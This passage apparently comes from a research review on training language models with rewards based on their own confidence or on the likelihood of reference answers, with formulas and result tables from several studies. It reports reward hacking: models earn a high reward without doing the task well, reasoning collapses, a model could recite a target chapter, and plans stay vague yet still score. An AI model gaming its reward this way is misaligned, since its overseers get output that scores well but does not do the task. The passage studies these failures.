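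The danger is greater if the model being trained also supplies the confidence score. Suppose each round of training reaches its ideal result, and the next round uses the new model's log-likelihood as the reward while keeping the penalty tied to the original model. If γ<sub>k</sub> is the power after round k, then

$$\gamma_{k+1} = 1 + \frac{\gamma_k}{\beta}$$

With a β of 2, the power rises and levels off at 2. Whenever β is 1 or less, the power grows without limit. With a β of 1/3, for example, it goes from 1 to 4, 13 and 40, and the model soon gives its most probable answer almost every time. Real training takes smaller steps and often uses other scores, but the feedback is similar, because each increase in confidence changes the measure used to reward the next one.

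In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier work that rewards based on a model's own confidence tend to lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward without doing the task well, or to a loss of variety.

#### Did judges like the results?

The closest experiment to a test of preference is Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use to train a model on self-certainty alone. For each maths problem, the model writes seven answers. An answer with self-certainty u gets the training signal

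$$A = \frac{u - \mathrm{mean}(u_1, \ldots, u_7)}{\mathrm{std}(u_1, \ldots, u_7)}$$

and training makes answers with a positive signal more likely. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so it has no built-in preference for short text, and the larger model's answers in fact grew longer.

The researchers then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These are length-adjusted win rates:

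| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.10 | 3.72 |
| Reward for correct maths answers | 4.03 | 6.91 |
| Reward for agreeing with the most common answer | not tested | 6.17 |
| Reward for self-certainty on maths | 4.28 | 7.10 |
| Reward for self-certainty on programming | not tested | 4.16 |

Training on self-certainty roughly doubled both models' win rates for general answers, as scored by the judge. But training on correct answers raised them by about the same amount, which suggests that the gain had little to do with confidence itself. Both models started out poor at following instructions, and the smaller one often wrote gibberish, so practice at writing coherent solutions of any kind could have helped. The programming version gained far less, but it also had a shorter training run and a lower learning rate.

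Intuitor's training prompts were maths and programming problems, and a model judged the answers. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have rewarded a model for confidence in its own stories, advice or essays and then had people or an LLM judge score them.

It is also unclear how long such gains last, even in maths. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether raising average self-certainty produces lasting improvement, and proposes using the signal selectively, after comparing each answer's certainty with that of other answers to the same problem. After training on maths, the method's final checkpoints had higher average accuracy than Intuitor's best intermediate checkpoints for all three starting models.

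### Rewarding reasoning that makes a good answer likely

A different kind of reward uses the model's probability for a reference answer that someone else wrote. The model first writes some reasoning z, and the reward is how likely that reasoning makes the reference answer a*:

$$R(z) = \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

The model can't earn this reward just by being confident, because the reference answer stays fixed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the reward on two kinds of text that no simple program can grade: mathematical proofs and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with mostly long, machine-written answers. They trained 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 and measured perplexity on 1,000 held-out reference answers from each set. Brackets show the average reasoning length in tokens, about five of which are formatting.

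| Data and model | Before training | Log-probability reward | Raw-probability reward | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama | 3.85 (134) | 2.56 (14) | 4.84 (59) | 2.56 |
| Alpaca, Qwen | 4.04 (84) | 2.44 (17) | 3.66 (17) | 2.44 |
| Proofs, Llama | 3.62 (474) | 3.04 (9) | 3.62 (470) | 3.04 |
| Proofs, Qwen | 3.27 (226) | 2.77 (5) | 3.27 (225) | 2.77 |

The log-probability reward matched ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the reference answers without reasoning. It did so by nearly eliminating the reasoning. One part of the update rule favours helpful reasoning and the other directly teaches the model the reference answer, so once little reasoning remained, only the second part had much effect.

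Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause of the initial drop. Before training, the model tended to give the reference answer a lower probability when its reasoning was longer, so the reward pushed it towards writing less. On maths problems with short answers, the reasoning shrank at first and then recovered, but on Alpaca and the proofs it stayed short. Penalising short reasoning kept it longer but made the results worse. When the researchers first taught the model to reason before answering, the length held steady, but the model still did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

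Raw probability failed as a reward because the probability of any particular long answer is almost zero. Suppose better reasoning raises the mean log-probability of a 200-token answer from -1 to -0.9. The log-probability reward rises by 20. The raw probability rises from about 10<sup>-87</sup> to 10<sup>-78</sup>, a huge relative increase, but the absolute change is so small that it provides almost no training signal.

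Matching fine-tuning in perplexity doesn't show that the answers are good, because perplexity was nearly the same quantity as the reward, and neither people nor LLM judges compared the models' answers. A model could predict Alpaca's reference answers better and still write answers that readers like less.

#### A test with human readers

There is better evidence for fiction. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a book. The model receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan, which a separate model uses to write the chapter. The reward is how much the plan raises the probability of the chapter the book's author wrote.

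People who compared pairs of generated chapters preferred those produced with this training. So a reward based on likelihood can lead to open-ended writing that readers prefer, at least when a human author's text supplies the target. Using a separate writing model may also matter, because the planner then has to produce a useful plan to raise its reward. A model that writes both the reasoning and the answer can raise its reward by learning to recite the author's chapter.

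A plan can still earn some reward without being specific. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a plan that states only that the chapter will be interesting. To discourage such plans, the paper subtracts a term for the likelihood of a random chapter from another book. A plan then keeps most of its reward only if it predicts something particular about this chapter, rather than making every chapter more probable.
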